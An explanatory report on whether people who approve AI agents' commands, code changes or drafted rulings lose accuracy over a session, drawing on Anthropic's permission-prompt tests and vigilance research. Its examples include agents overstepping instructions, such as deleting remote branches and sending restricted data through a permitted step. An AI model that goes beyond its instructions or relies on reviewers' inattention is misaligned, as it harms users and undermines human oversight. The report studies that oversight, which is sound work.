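# Time on task and the quality of human review of AI-generated proposals

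## What does a reviewer of AI proposals do, and how would a decline show?

In human review of AI proposals, an AI system suggests a step and a person decides whether it goes ahead. The proposal can be a computer command, a piece of text, a change to a program or a ruling on somebody's benefits. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), defines such oversight as the work of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Companies and public bodies rely on human review as a safeguard, and some laws require it.

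As a safeguard, human review depends on how well the reviewer judges each item, and some reviewers see hundreds of items a day. Long before AI agents existed, researchers studied whether people can sustain this kind of judgment in factories, hospitals and psychology laboratories, and their results conflict. People who approved a coding agent's commands caught far fewer dangerous ones late in a session, while experts in breast screening lost no measurable ability to find cancers. Comparing such findings requires a fairly precise definition of the reviewer's job and of what counts as a decline.

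### Three reviewing jobs

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software on a user's behalf. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, has a manual mode in which it stops and shows the user a permission prompt before it runs a command or modifies a file. This mode was the default on individual and team plans until August 2026. In one case from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code base). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, picked out those that fitted a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The command looks ordinary, so to refuse it a reviewer has to remember the original request, notice that the command goes beyond it, and realise that nobody can undo the deletion. Users face dozens or hundreds of these decisions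 a day, often in the middle of other work, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

An AI-written code change reaches the reviewer later, after the agent has completed a whole piece of work and submitted it as a pull request, a bundle of edits that a developer reads before it joins the shared code. At Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, agents run research experiments overnight and engineers find finished pull requests in the morning. The reviewer has much more to read than a one-line command and wrote none of it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how experienced developers take shortcuts here, assuming that code is correct if it passes its automated tests and treating the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do.

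The third example is a case file from Nevada, where an AI tool reads the transcript of an unemployment benefits appeal, compares it with earlier cases and the law, and drafts a decision. A state appeals referee checks the findings and the cited law, then issues the ruling. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the check takes three to five minutes, whereas the referee's work once took hours. An agency spokesperson told The Nevada Independent that the check takes 10 to 30 minutes.

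These jobs differ greatly in pace, from seconds to half an hour per item, and in the amount of material. In all of them, the reviewer accepts or rejects proposals, some of which are bad, without being told which.

### Four things that people call fatigue

Anthropic and Mitchell et al. both use the term "approval fatigue" for when users stop paying close attention to what they approve. The term describes only the behaviour. At least four quantities could cause it, and writers on the subject often conflate them.

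One measure of time on task is the number of minutes since the last break. Most laboratory work concerns this measure. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* (Gyles, Yamani and McCarley) cites evidence that detection sometimes begins to decline within five minutes of the start. Another measure is the number of items reviewed. A developer may get 50 permission prompts in ten minutes or over a whole afternoon, and if repetition alone causes the decline, it should be similar in both cases.

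Time on task is different from hours into a shift or the time of day. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) notes that industrial quality inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. A late-shift decline may be partly due to sleep and the time of day, which a ten-minute break cannot change.

Finally, familiarity builds up over weeks. A person who has approved thousands of harmless prompts may respond less and less to each new one, which psychologists call habituation. Skip Daly, a Nevada state senator, had this worry about the appeals tool: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Anthropic's usage data are consistent with the worry. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage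 points every five weeks. Growing comfort would produce that trend, but so would a change in who uses the product.

"Time on task" means the first two of these quantities: how long, or for how many items, a person has been reviewing since the last break. In ordinary work all four rise together. Someone two hours into a session has also seen more items, and it is later in the day. A study that compares only "early" with "late" therefore cannot show which one caused a decline. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A break resets the minutes and the item count, but it probably would not undo a habit of several months.

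### Catch rate, false rejection rate and what lies behind them

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, provides the standard measures. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring the same way. The theory assumes that every proposal raises some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Bad proposals raise more on average, but the two groups overlap, so some good proposals look more suspicious than some bad ones. The reviewer rejects any proposal that raises more than a certain amount of suspicion.

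The catch rate is the share of bad proposals that the reviewer rejects. The false rejection rate is the share of good proposals that the reviewer rejects. Both depend on two separate things. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well the reviewer tells bad items from good ones. The decision threshold is how much suspicion the reviewer needs before rejecting. The formula for discrimination is

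d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate).

The function z converts a percentage into the point on a bell curve that has that percentage of the curve to its left. The curve has an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, z(16%) is about −1 and z(5%) is −1.64. If the good and bad proposals are pictured as two bell curves along a scale of suspicion, the subtraction gives the distance between their averages. The catch rate determines how far the threshold lies below the average bad proposal, and the false rejection rate determines how far it lies above the average good one. Together, those two distances make up the gap between the averages, which is d′ when measured in standard deviations. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 cannot tell good proposals from bad ones.

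The usual measure of the threshold is c = −½[z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]. c is 0 when the threshold lies midway between the two averages.

The meaning of c depends on what counts as the "signal", which here is a bad proposal. A positive c then means that the reviewer needs a lot of suspicion before rejecting, and so approves more proposals, both good and bad. Papers differ on this convention. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a negative c marks a readiness to reject, as it does here. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the task is to recognise correct advice, so a negative c marks a readiness to accept the AI's suggestions. Stanislaw and Todorov add that some authors omit the minus sign when calculating c.

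Suppose a reviewer starts a session catching 84% of bad proposals and wrongly rejecting 16% of good ones, but later catches only 69% of the bad ones. The table shows three ways this could have happened.

| | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Late, with poorer discrimination | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Late, with a stricter threshold | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
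| Late, approving 18% of items unread | 69% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.3 |

The catch rate is the same in all three late rows. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) argue in *Beyond detection rate* that studies should not report detection alone, because false rejections go up when discrimination falls and go down when the threshold becomes stricter. A reviewer who sometimes does not look still judges the items they read as well as ever, but the formulas count the skipped items as a mixture of poorer discrimination and a stricter threshold. Gyles and colleagues explain that no better formula can fix this, because accept-or-reject data contain only two numbers, too few to estimate discrimination, threshold, lapses and guesses together.

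Another difficulty is that false rejections cannot fall if they are already close to zero. A stricter threshold for rejecting then looks just like lost discrimination, as Skinner and Giesbrecht point out. Permission prompts have this problem. Claude Code users refuse only 3% of them, so if nearly all are harmless, the false rejection rate cannot be much above 3%.

Stanislaw and Todorov report that the decline among industrial inspectors usually comes from a shift in threshold, and that employers have adopted remedies that would fail if poorer discrimination were the cause. A threshold can also be strict from the first minute, without any tiredness. The campaign group Privacy International examined documents on a tool that recommends immigration action to officials at the UK Home Office. Officials had to write an explanation when they rejected a recommendation but not when they accepted one.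 The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's information regulator, that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections and encourages staff to reject where the action is not appropriate. Even so, the extra work of rejecting gives staff a reason to want more suspicion before they do it. Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts against welfare recipients automatically, faced cruder pressure. The EDPS describes employees who passed debt notices without proper review while performance targets put volume ahead of accuracy.

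Discrimination (d′) depends on the material as well as the reviewer. If harder proposals arrive late in the day, d′ will fall even for a reviewer who doesn't tire. It will also be low if the screen doesn't show the fact needed to recognize a bad proposal. A fair test of time on task has to hold constant both the difficulty of the proposals and the information on the screen.

### Why an approval rate proves nothing alone

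The approval rate, the share of proposals that reviewers approve, is the easiest figure for organisations to obtain, but little can be concluded from it about how well reviewers catch bad proposals. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals are bad. This share of bad items, 1%, is called the prevalence (a low prevalence can itself affect how well people search). One reviewer rejects 9 of the bad proposals and 21 good ones. Another rejects 30 good proposals and none of the bad ones. Both approve 970 proposals, so both have an approval rate of 97%.

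| | Bad proposals rejected | Good proposals rejected | Approval rate | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 9 of 10 | 21 of 990 | 97% | 90% | 2.1% |
| Useless reviewer | 0 of 10 | 30 of 990 | 97% | 0% | 3.0% |

A rate of 0% has a z of minus infinity, so d′ for the useless reviewer needs a small correction. Stanislaw and Todorov describe one that works reasonably well, which adds 0.5 to the number of rejections in each group and 1 to the number of items in each group. With that correction for both reviewers, d′ is about 3.1 for the careful one and 0.2 for the useless one. Someone who rejected 30 proposals at random would also miss all ten bad ones about three times out of four.

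Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and an earlier Anthropic figure was 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, and contrasts it with the agent's plans, 39% of which users reject. That is plausible, but the company also grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and an attentive user would approve nearly all of those too. People may reject more plans because they read them more closely, or because more of the plans are wrong or not what they wanted.

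A catch rate needs to be reported with a false rejection rate, because a reviewer who rejects nearly everything will catch nearly every error. Chen and colleagues had five language models, in place of people, review recommendations that were either correct or contained a planted error. The models caught between 99% and 100% of the errors. But as the account of the work behind the recommendation grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most easily swayed model rejected rose from 58% to 96%.

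Low prevalence also makes the catch rate hard to measure. If ten proposals in a thousand are bad, each miss lowers the catch rate by ten percentage points. If the session is split into halves with five bad proposals each, each miss lowers that half's catch rate by twenty points. Chance variation could easily hide a real decline, or suggest one that didn't happen.

### Faster review: practice or neglect?

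Reviewers often speed up as they go on. They may have learned where the faults usually are, or they may have stopped looking. The Nevada referee who needs five minutes for what once took hours could be saving time because the tool now does the drafting, or could be skimming, and the times alone are not enough to tell which. Reviewers also face pressure to work faster. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, notes that a person who reviews every command becomes the bottleneck once agent sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

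*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) gave 290 people 20 word puzzles with known answers and asked whether a given theme was present in each. Some participants saw a plain recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, while others got tools for exploring the evidence and no recommendation. Those with the plain recommendation averaged 28.9 seconds per decision and the explorers 48.5, but the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Signal detection measures showed that people who saw recommendations said yes to a theme on less evidence than people who worked without AI. Those who saw only the recommendation, or the recommendation with an explanation, needed even less evidence in the last ten puzzles than in the first ten. Every group also became better at telling whether a theme was present. The exercise took a median of 35 minutes, so it has little bearing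 on a full working day, but it does show that people can improve with practice while their threshold for saying yes drifts.

Gyles and colleagues found a similar mixture in a monitoring task, in which participants judged from columns of three-digit numbers whether a rare signal was present. Participants lapsed more often in the last four minutes than in the first four, but their estimates became more precise on the items they did attend to. The two changes partly cancelled out, so the observable responses changed only a little.

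Both teams could distinguish practice from neglect because they knew the right answer to every item. In real review, someone has to supply those answers by having experts re-examine a sample of decisions or by planting known errors in the queue. Waiting for consequences may reveal a bad command that a reviewer approved, for example when it deletes something, but a good command that a reviewer refused never runs, so the false rejection goes unrecorded.

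## What happens when people approve an AI agent's actions one after another?

### One dangerous command per session

In the largest direct test of how well people review an agent's commands, each participant saw one planted error. Anthropic commissioned the test before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. In auto mode, an AI classifier checks the agent's commands in place of the user, and Anthropic wanted to know whether this was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a test environment, away from their own code. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

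Testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused the command about 17% of the time when they met it early in a session, and about 5% of the time after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

The low initial catch rate of 17% is at least as striking as the later fall to 5%, which has attracted the attention. If all the testers had performed at the early rate, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. The decline during the sessions therefore explains roughly 36 of the 910 misses, unless most of it happens within the first few prompts, which an average for "early" would hide. The other misses came from people who were approving clearly dangerous commands from the start.

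Some of that probably reflects the setting. A tester loses nothing if a command wipes a disposable environment, and may reasonably assume that the study's organisers have made it safe. On the other hand, knowing they are being evaluated should make testers more careful. Anthropic calls the participants "paid developers" in a chart caption and "paid professional testers" in the text, and it describes the commands only as clearly dangerous. This makes it hard to judge how many of the commands a working engineer would have refused on a real project.

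Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, since it published the results in its announcement of the new default. The classifier has done less well on other material. In an earlier Anthropic test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, and *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a considerably higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous requests. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems personally. That advice depends on reviewers doing much better than the testers did, and the experiment included no group that knew to look for dangerous commands.

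### Who reached the fiftieth prompt?

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so comparing early and late commands means comparing different people. That comparison would be fair if the vendor had randomly assigned when the command appeared. Anthropic writes that the swap came "partway through each session" but does not report how the vendor chose the point or how many testers had seen 50 prompts by then.

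The published rates limit how large the late group could have been. If every tester was in either an early group that caught 17% or a late group that caught 5%, the late group must have been 28% of the total, or about 300 people, to bring the average down to 13.6%. If a middle group caught something in between, the late group was smaller. With 300 late testers, a 5% rate means 15 catches, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 8%, far below the early rate. With 60 testers, there would be three catches and an interval from 1% to 14%, which still points to a decline. With 20 testers, there would be one catch, and the true rate could be as high as 25%, which is above the early rate.

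A large late group would not solve the other problem, which is that people who reach the fiftieth prompt may differ from those who do not. If the vendor chose the moment by the clock, hasty testers would be more likely to have passed 50 prompts, because approving without reading is faster. Suppose that careful testers catch 25% of dangerous commands and hasty ones 3%, and that neither rate changes during the session. A group with 64% careful testers would then catch 17%, and a group with 9% careful testers would catch 5%. A difference in who reaches the later prompts could therefore in principle produce the whole decline, but only if the late group had almost no careful testers. A mixture of this effect and a real decline seems more likely.

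The classifier's steady rate also suggests that the commands shown late were no harder to judge than those shown early, at least for a machine. If the later commands had been subtler, the classifier would probably have missed more of them too.

### Two readings of the fall from 17% to 5%

A real decline could still be a loss of discrimination or a stricter threshold for refusing, and Anthropic gives no false rejection rate that would tell the two apart. Assume that early in the session they refused 3% of harmless prompts, which is the share of all prompts that Claude Code users refuse. The z value is −0.954 for 17% and −1.881 for 3%, so

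d′ = −0.954 − (−1.881) = 0.93.

If testers still refuse 3% of harmless prompts after the fiftieth, their d′ is −1.645 + 1.881 = 0.24, and they have almost lost the ability to tell a dangerous command from a harmless one. If they refuse only 0.5% of harmless prompts, which has a z of −2.576, their d′ is −1.645 + 2.576 = 0.93. In that case they distinguish the two as well as before, and only their threshold for refusing has changed. The last row of the table shows testers who judge as they did at the start but approve 71% of prompts without reading them, which reduces the refusal rates for dangerous and harmless prompts by the same proportion.

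| | Catch rate | Assumed false rejection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| After 50 prompts, with poorer discrimination | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| After 50 prompts, with a stricter threshold | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 |
| After 50 prompts, approving 71% unread | 5% | 0.9% | 0.73 | 2.01 |

(c rises in the second row as well because it measures the distance from the midpoint between the two curves, and the midpoint moves when the curves draw closer together.)

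Poorer discrimination is the least plausible of these as the sole cause, because testers would have to keep refusing harmless prompts as often as ever while letting more dangerous ones through. Growing trust in the agent or clicking without reading would reduce both kinds of refusal. The false rejection rate late in testers' sessions would be better evidence than this argument from plausibility, and it could be calculated if the vendor logged the harmless prompts they answered then. Among 2,000 such prompts, a rate of 3%, as expected from poorer discrimination alone, would give 60 refusals. A rate of 0.5%, as expected if growing trust made the threshold for refusal stricter, would give 10. Unread approvals would give about 18, so they would be harder to distinguish from a stricter threshold.

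### Approvals in ordinary use

Data from real users cover far more decisions but don't show how approval changes over time, because the 97% approval rate for permission prompts is an average over all positions in all sessions. It also excludes prompts that users have turned off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point either bypassed permissions altogether or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. Of active command-line users, 5% have a rule that allows any shell command, and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. People who got tired of approving prompts may therefore be missing from the approval rate.

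The 39% rejection rate for plans is also an overall average. Plans come up less often than permission prompts, which may help explain why users reject a larger share of them.

Users also come to rely on the agent more over periods much longer than a session. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from Anthropic's usage data that new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users do so more often.

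Anthropic also tried to compare harm under manual approval and in auto mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured severity, with 0 for a reversible action on local files, 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level.

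The harmful share of flagged sessions depends on how many sessions the pipeline flags, as well as how many do serious harm. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 sessions do serious harm in either mode, and that the pipeline flags 160 per 100,000 manual sessions but 420 per 100,000 automatic ones, perhaps because agents that run unattended trigger more minor alarms. The harmful share of flagged sessions is then 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode, though the two are equally dangerous. Users also choose their mode, and people who work directly on a production database, where mistakes can do more damage, have good reason to keep manual approval on. The comparison shows that some serious harm gets past manual approval. It doesn't show that switching modes would have prevented that harm, and it doesn't test whether approval gets worse as a session goes on.

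Developers' accounts of their own behavior are consistent with thin review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully review most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. They seem to save their attention for the code, although a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace there. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not, so knowing about the danger is evidently not enough to prevent it. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describe becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, which they blame on time pressure, information overload and fatigue. Such accounts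 help identify possible causes, but people can't reliably report when they stopped looking.

### Short sessions with both error rates

Two experiments from 2026 report the false rejection rate that Anthropic's study lacks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people without a software background to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. In the manual approval condition, 34 people approved or rejected each of the assistant's 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants rejected 59.6% of these and 5.9% of the actions the task required.

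Participants spent 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each. The catch rate depended heavily on the action. 88% of participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some of the approvals counted as misses are debatable, since many people would welcome the phone call.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied dangers that the approval prompt does not reveal. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent builds a file from the raw invoice rows, then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are allowed, and the file name looks ordinary. Eighty volunteers, split among four interfaces, each made 12 decisions, half of them on malicious requests. Participants approved 55%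 of the malicious requests with a conventional prompt and 24.2% with a display that quoted the user's original restriction, listed the relevant earlier steps and stated their combined effect.

The table converts both studies' results into the measures used above, with d′ and c calculated from the overall rates.

| | Share of bad proposals | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
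| Yan, manual approval | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined-effect display | 50% | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The fuller display seems to have helped people tell safe commands from unsafe ones and also made them more willing to refuse. The estimates are rough, with only 20 people per interface. Most of the gain came from showing the information at all, since a plain chronological log with the same facts already cut unsafe approvals to 32.5%. The further difference could be chance. Still, the catch rate shifted by 31 points depending on what the screen showed, compared with a 12-point difference between early and late testers in Anthropic's study. Changing the contents of the prompt therefore looks like a better first step for catching more bad commands than changing the length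 of the session.

Catch rates of 45% to 76% are also well above the 17% that Anthropic's testers caught early on. The participants and the dangers differed, so the gap can't be attributed to any single cause, but bad proposals were common in the two smaller experiments and very rare in Anthropic's. Hossain and colleagues warn that professional reviewers who rarely see a violation may behave differently.

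Neither experiment can show whether people catch fewer bad actions as a session goes on. Yan used two action orders to keep the bad actions from clustering at the end, and Hossain and colleagues included trial order in their statistical model, but neither reports the catch rate at each position in the sequence. Each person also made only 12 or 18 decisions, so the sessions ended long before the fiftieth prompt.

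*To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports on a longer session, lasting up to 60 minutes. In it, 55 programming students used a tool that suggested one line of code at a time and occasionally offered a deliberately wrong line, such as one that counted down when the student needed to count up. Students who accepted a larger share of all suggestions with a single keypress also accepted more of the wrong ones (a rank correlation of 0.73). Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because someone who accepts nearly everything will accept the errors too, whether or not they could have recognised them. The researchers added up each student's results over the whole session, but the tool stored the time of every event, so the same records could show whether students missed more wrong lines towards the end.

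Other work assumes the decline. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates ten-task sessions in which each prompt makes the next approval more likely, and compares rules for when an agent should ask for approval. The ranking of the rules changes with the assumed strength of the fatigue, so direct measurements are valuable, but very few exist.

### A coding study in which people improved

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared earlier with later work by the same people and found that their performance improved. In the experiment, 36 participants completed six Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent delivered one correct solution, one with a visible defect that made the automatic checks fail, and one with a silent defect that the checks missed. The order varied between participants. The instructions warned that the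 checks covered only basic functions.

The silent defects were errors a reviewer is meant to catch. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. In a timetable task, it merged two back-to-back classes in the same room. Participants could find such defects by reading the code or by testing an example that exposed them, such as a charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

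Participants readily noticed the visible defects but fixed only 28 of 71 silent ones (39%). They fixed 10 of 36 (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second, and the improvement remained after the researchers allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks. Catch rates ranged from 8% for the timetable task to 75% for the billing task.

Participants did better in the second round because the quality of their checking improved. They more often chose a test that could reveal the defect and, above all, they more often understood the result. When a test produced evidence of the defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 attempts in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. They did not check more often. In both rounds, about 91% of attempts included some check beyond the compulsory one, so a log that only counted tests or clicks would not have shown the improvement.

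But between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. One participant, who had expected to pass all three and failed one, said this made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. The gain could come from that feedback, from practice, or from working out what the study was about. Few reviewers learn halfway through a workday what they have missed. The result is compatible with a decline under ordinary conditions, but it shows that other factors can outweigh time on task, at least over six tasks of several minutes each. Benk and Miller's participants also became better at judging their word puzzles as they went along.

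Participants' confidence was almost useless for telling whether they had missed a defect. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 (79%) of the 43 silent defects they missed, and the feedback barely changed these ratings. Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. The longer times include the repair itself, so they do not prove that slower reading finds more defects. Heart rate and breathing did not differ reliably between caught and missed defects. Bodily arousal fell gradually over the session, while detection rose.

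A smaller finding in the same data is more relevant to long runs of harmless prompts. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If this result held up, it would mean that a single success can undo the alertness a failure creates. However, the second group contained only six people, and one more fix would have doubled its rate. Over the whole experiment, people who had already met a visible failure did no better on silent defects than people who had not (40% against 39%). Anthropic's testers saw no visible failure beforehand, as far as the published design shows, and some had approved at least fifty prompts in a row, or close to it, before the dangerous one appeared.

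## Why does attention fall in long monitoring tasks?

Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but the published results do not show why. Psychologists have studied a similar decline since the Second World War, when British aircrew used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The radar observers were well trained and motivated, yet as a patrol went on they missed more and more of the blips that marked submarines, according to the US National Academies' chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem for the Royal Air Force, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025). His experiments became the model for research on the vigilance decrement, the fall in detection of rare events as a monitoring task goes on.

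### The clock test

Mackworth imitated a radar screen with a blank clock face. *Vigilance* (See, 2014), a review of the research for sentry duty at US nuclear sites, describes a black pointer that moved 0.3 inches around the edge once a second. Occasionally it jumped 0.6 inches instead, and observers pressed a key whenever they saw this signal. It came about 12 times per half-hour, according to io9's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, or once in about 150 movements. Observers usually watched for two hours.

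Pressing the key corresponds to rejecting a proposal, so a false alarm (a key press without a double jump) corresponds to a false rejection.

Accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more slowly for the rest of the session. Other laboratories found curves of the same shape. Klein and Feltmate (2025) reproduce three of them in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field. In one, the catch rate fell from about 85% to 75%, and in the other two it fell from about 70% to just over 50%. See cites an estimate that the decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

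In those three curves, the number of catches fell by about 12% to 30%. Anthropic's late testers caught about 70% fewer commands than its early ones. Either something beyond the ordinary decline in monitoring tasks affects people who approve commands, or comparing different testers made the fall look larger than it was.

Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a group who watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. After an hour they received a single message encouraging them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. The call both interrupted and encouraged them, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two helped. Mackworth warned another group to expect more signals after an hour, when an aircraft on a second display would supposedly enter a danger zone, but the warning had no effect.

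### When discrimination falls

Early researchers counted only missed signals, so they couldn't tell whether observers became worse at seeing double jumps or more reluctant to report them. Klein and Feltmate recount that two teams applied signal detection theory to the question in 1963 and got opposite answers. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers' threshold for reporting a signal became stricter, while their ability to distinguish signals from non-signals held steady. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor, whose observers watched for a brief pause in a moving clock hand, found that this ability fell.

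Raja Parasuraman and D. R. Davies reconciled many of the conflicting results in 1977 by classifying the tasks. Discrimination fell only when items came quickly, at intervals of 2.5 seconds or less, and the observer had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. They called tasks that require this comparison successive. In a simultaneous task, the item itself contains everything the observer needs.

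In an experiment Parasuraman published in 1979, listeners heard 15 or 30 sounds a minute for three 15-minute blocks. In the successive version, the signal was a slightly louder version of a repeated tone, so listeners had to remember the normal loudness. In the simultaneous version, listeners heard bursts of noise, and the signal was a tone within a burst. Correct detections and false alarms declined in all four combinations of task and speed, which suggests that listeners adopted a stricter threshold for reporting a signal. But d′, which measures how well listeners could distinguish signals from other sounds, fell only in the successive task at 30 sounds a minute.

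In 1995 Judi See and colleagues published a meta-analysis that made lost discrimination look much more common. They statistically pooled results from 138 experimental conditions in 42 studies from 1980 to 1992. For each condition, they divided the fall in discrimination between the first and last periods by a measure of the random variation in the scores. The result was above zero in the vast majority of conditions, with an average of 0.73 and a median of 0.55.

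They also separated sensory tasks, where the signal is a physical change such as a brighter light, from cognitive tasks, where it depends on letters or numbers. Pace mattered in some types of task but hardly at all in others. The table gives the loss their statistical model predicted as the pace rose from 5 to 60 items a minute.

| | Sensory task | Cognitive task |
|---|---|---|
| Everything needed is in the item | Loss shrinks modestly at higher speed | Loss grows from near zero to about 0.5 |
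| Comparison with a remembered standard | Loss grows from near zero to about 1.0 | Loss shrinks modestly at higher speed |

Reviewing an agent's command is a cognitive task. If the reviewer has to remember the user's original request, the task belongs in the bottom right cell, where a slow pace does not protect against the loss of attention. If the screen shows the request beside the command, the task moves to the top right cell, where the predicted loss is close to zero at slow speeds. Participants in Yan's experiment took about 8 seconds per decision, or 7 to 8 decisions a minute, which is near the slow end. These predictions are extrapolated from laboratory tasks with much simpler material, but they give another reason to display the original request, besides the higher catch rate that Hossain and colleagues measured.

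### Can a stricter threshold pass for lost discrimination?

The meta-analysis's reliability depends on how well the studies it pooled measured discrimination. When false alarms are already close to zero, as with refusals of harmless permission prompts, a stricter threshold looks like lost discrimination. Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many modern vigilance tasks have this flaw because they are too short or too easy to produce enough false alarms.

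One experiment tested whether people become worse at telling targets from other items during a long task. Participants watched a stream of words and responded to any that named a four-legged animal. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects, which people are unlikely to mistake for animals. For a second group, some of the other words were lures that named animals without four legs, and these appeared as often as the targets. When the researchers calculated discrimination from all responses, it seemed to fall in both groups. When they compared responses to targets only with responses to lures, where false alarms had room to decline, discrimination held steady and only the threshold for responding changed.

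Another measure of discrimination, A′ ("A-prime"), has a related fault. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect performance, and researchers have often chosen it because it supposedly needs fewer assumptions than d′. In simulations from 2021 that Klein and Feltmate describe, A′ fell whenever the threshold moved away from neutral, even though true discrimination stayed the same. With a true d′ of 3, for example, moving c from 0 to 1 lowers A′ from about 0.96 to 0.92. Klein and Feltmate had reported a smaller fall, from 0.905 to 0.886, as a loss of discrimination. They now qualify that finding, because in a large study with a similar task the loss appeared only among people who started with very few false alarms. Another measure, Az, calculated with the small correction for extreme rates, performed well in the simulations even when false alarms were close to zero.

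Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, defended the older view that discrimination falls during long tasks. They pointed out that d′ and the threshold are both calculated from the catch and false alarm rates, so if a shortage of false alarms distorts one, it also distorts the other and cannot prove that only the threshold moved. They also objected that the lure experiment involves three kinds of item (targets, lures and ordinary words), while the standard theory describes two. Both objections seem fair. Thomson and colleagues showed that a threshold shift can look like lost discrimination. This is a good reason to doubt many earlier results, but it does not establish that discrimination never falls.

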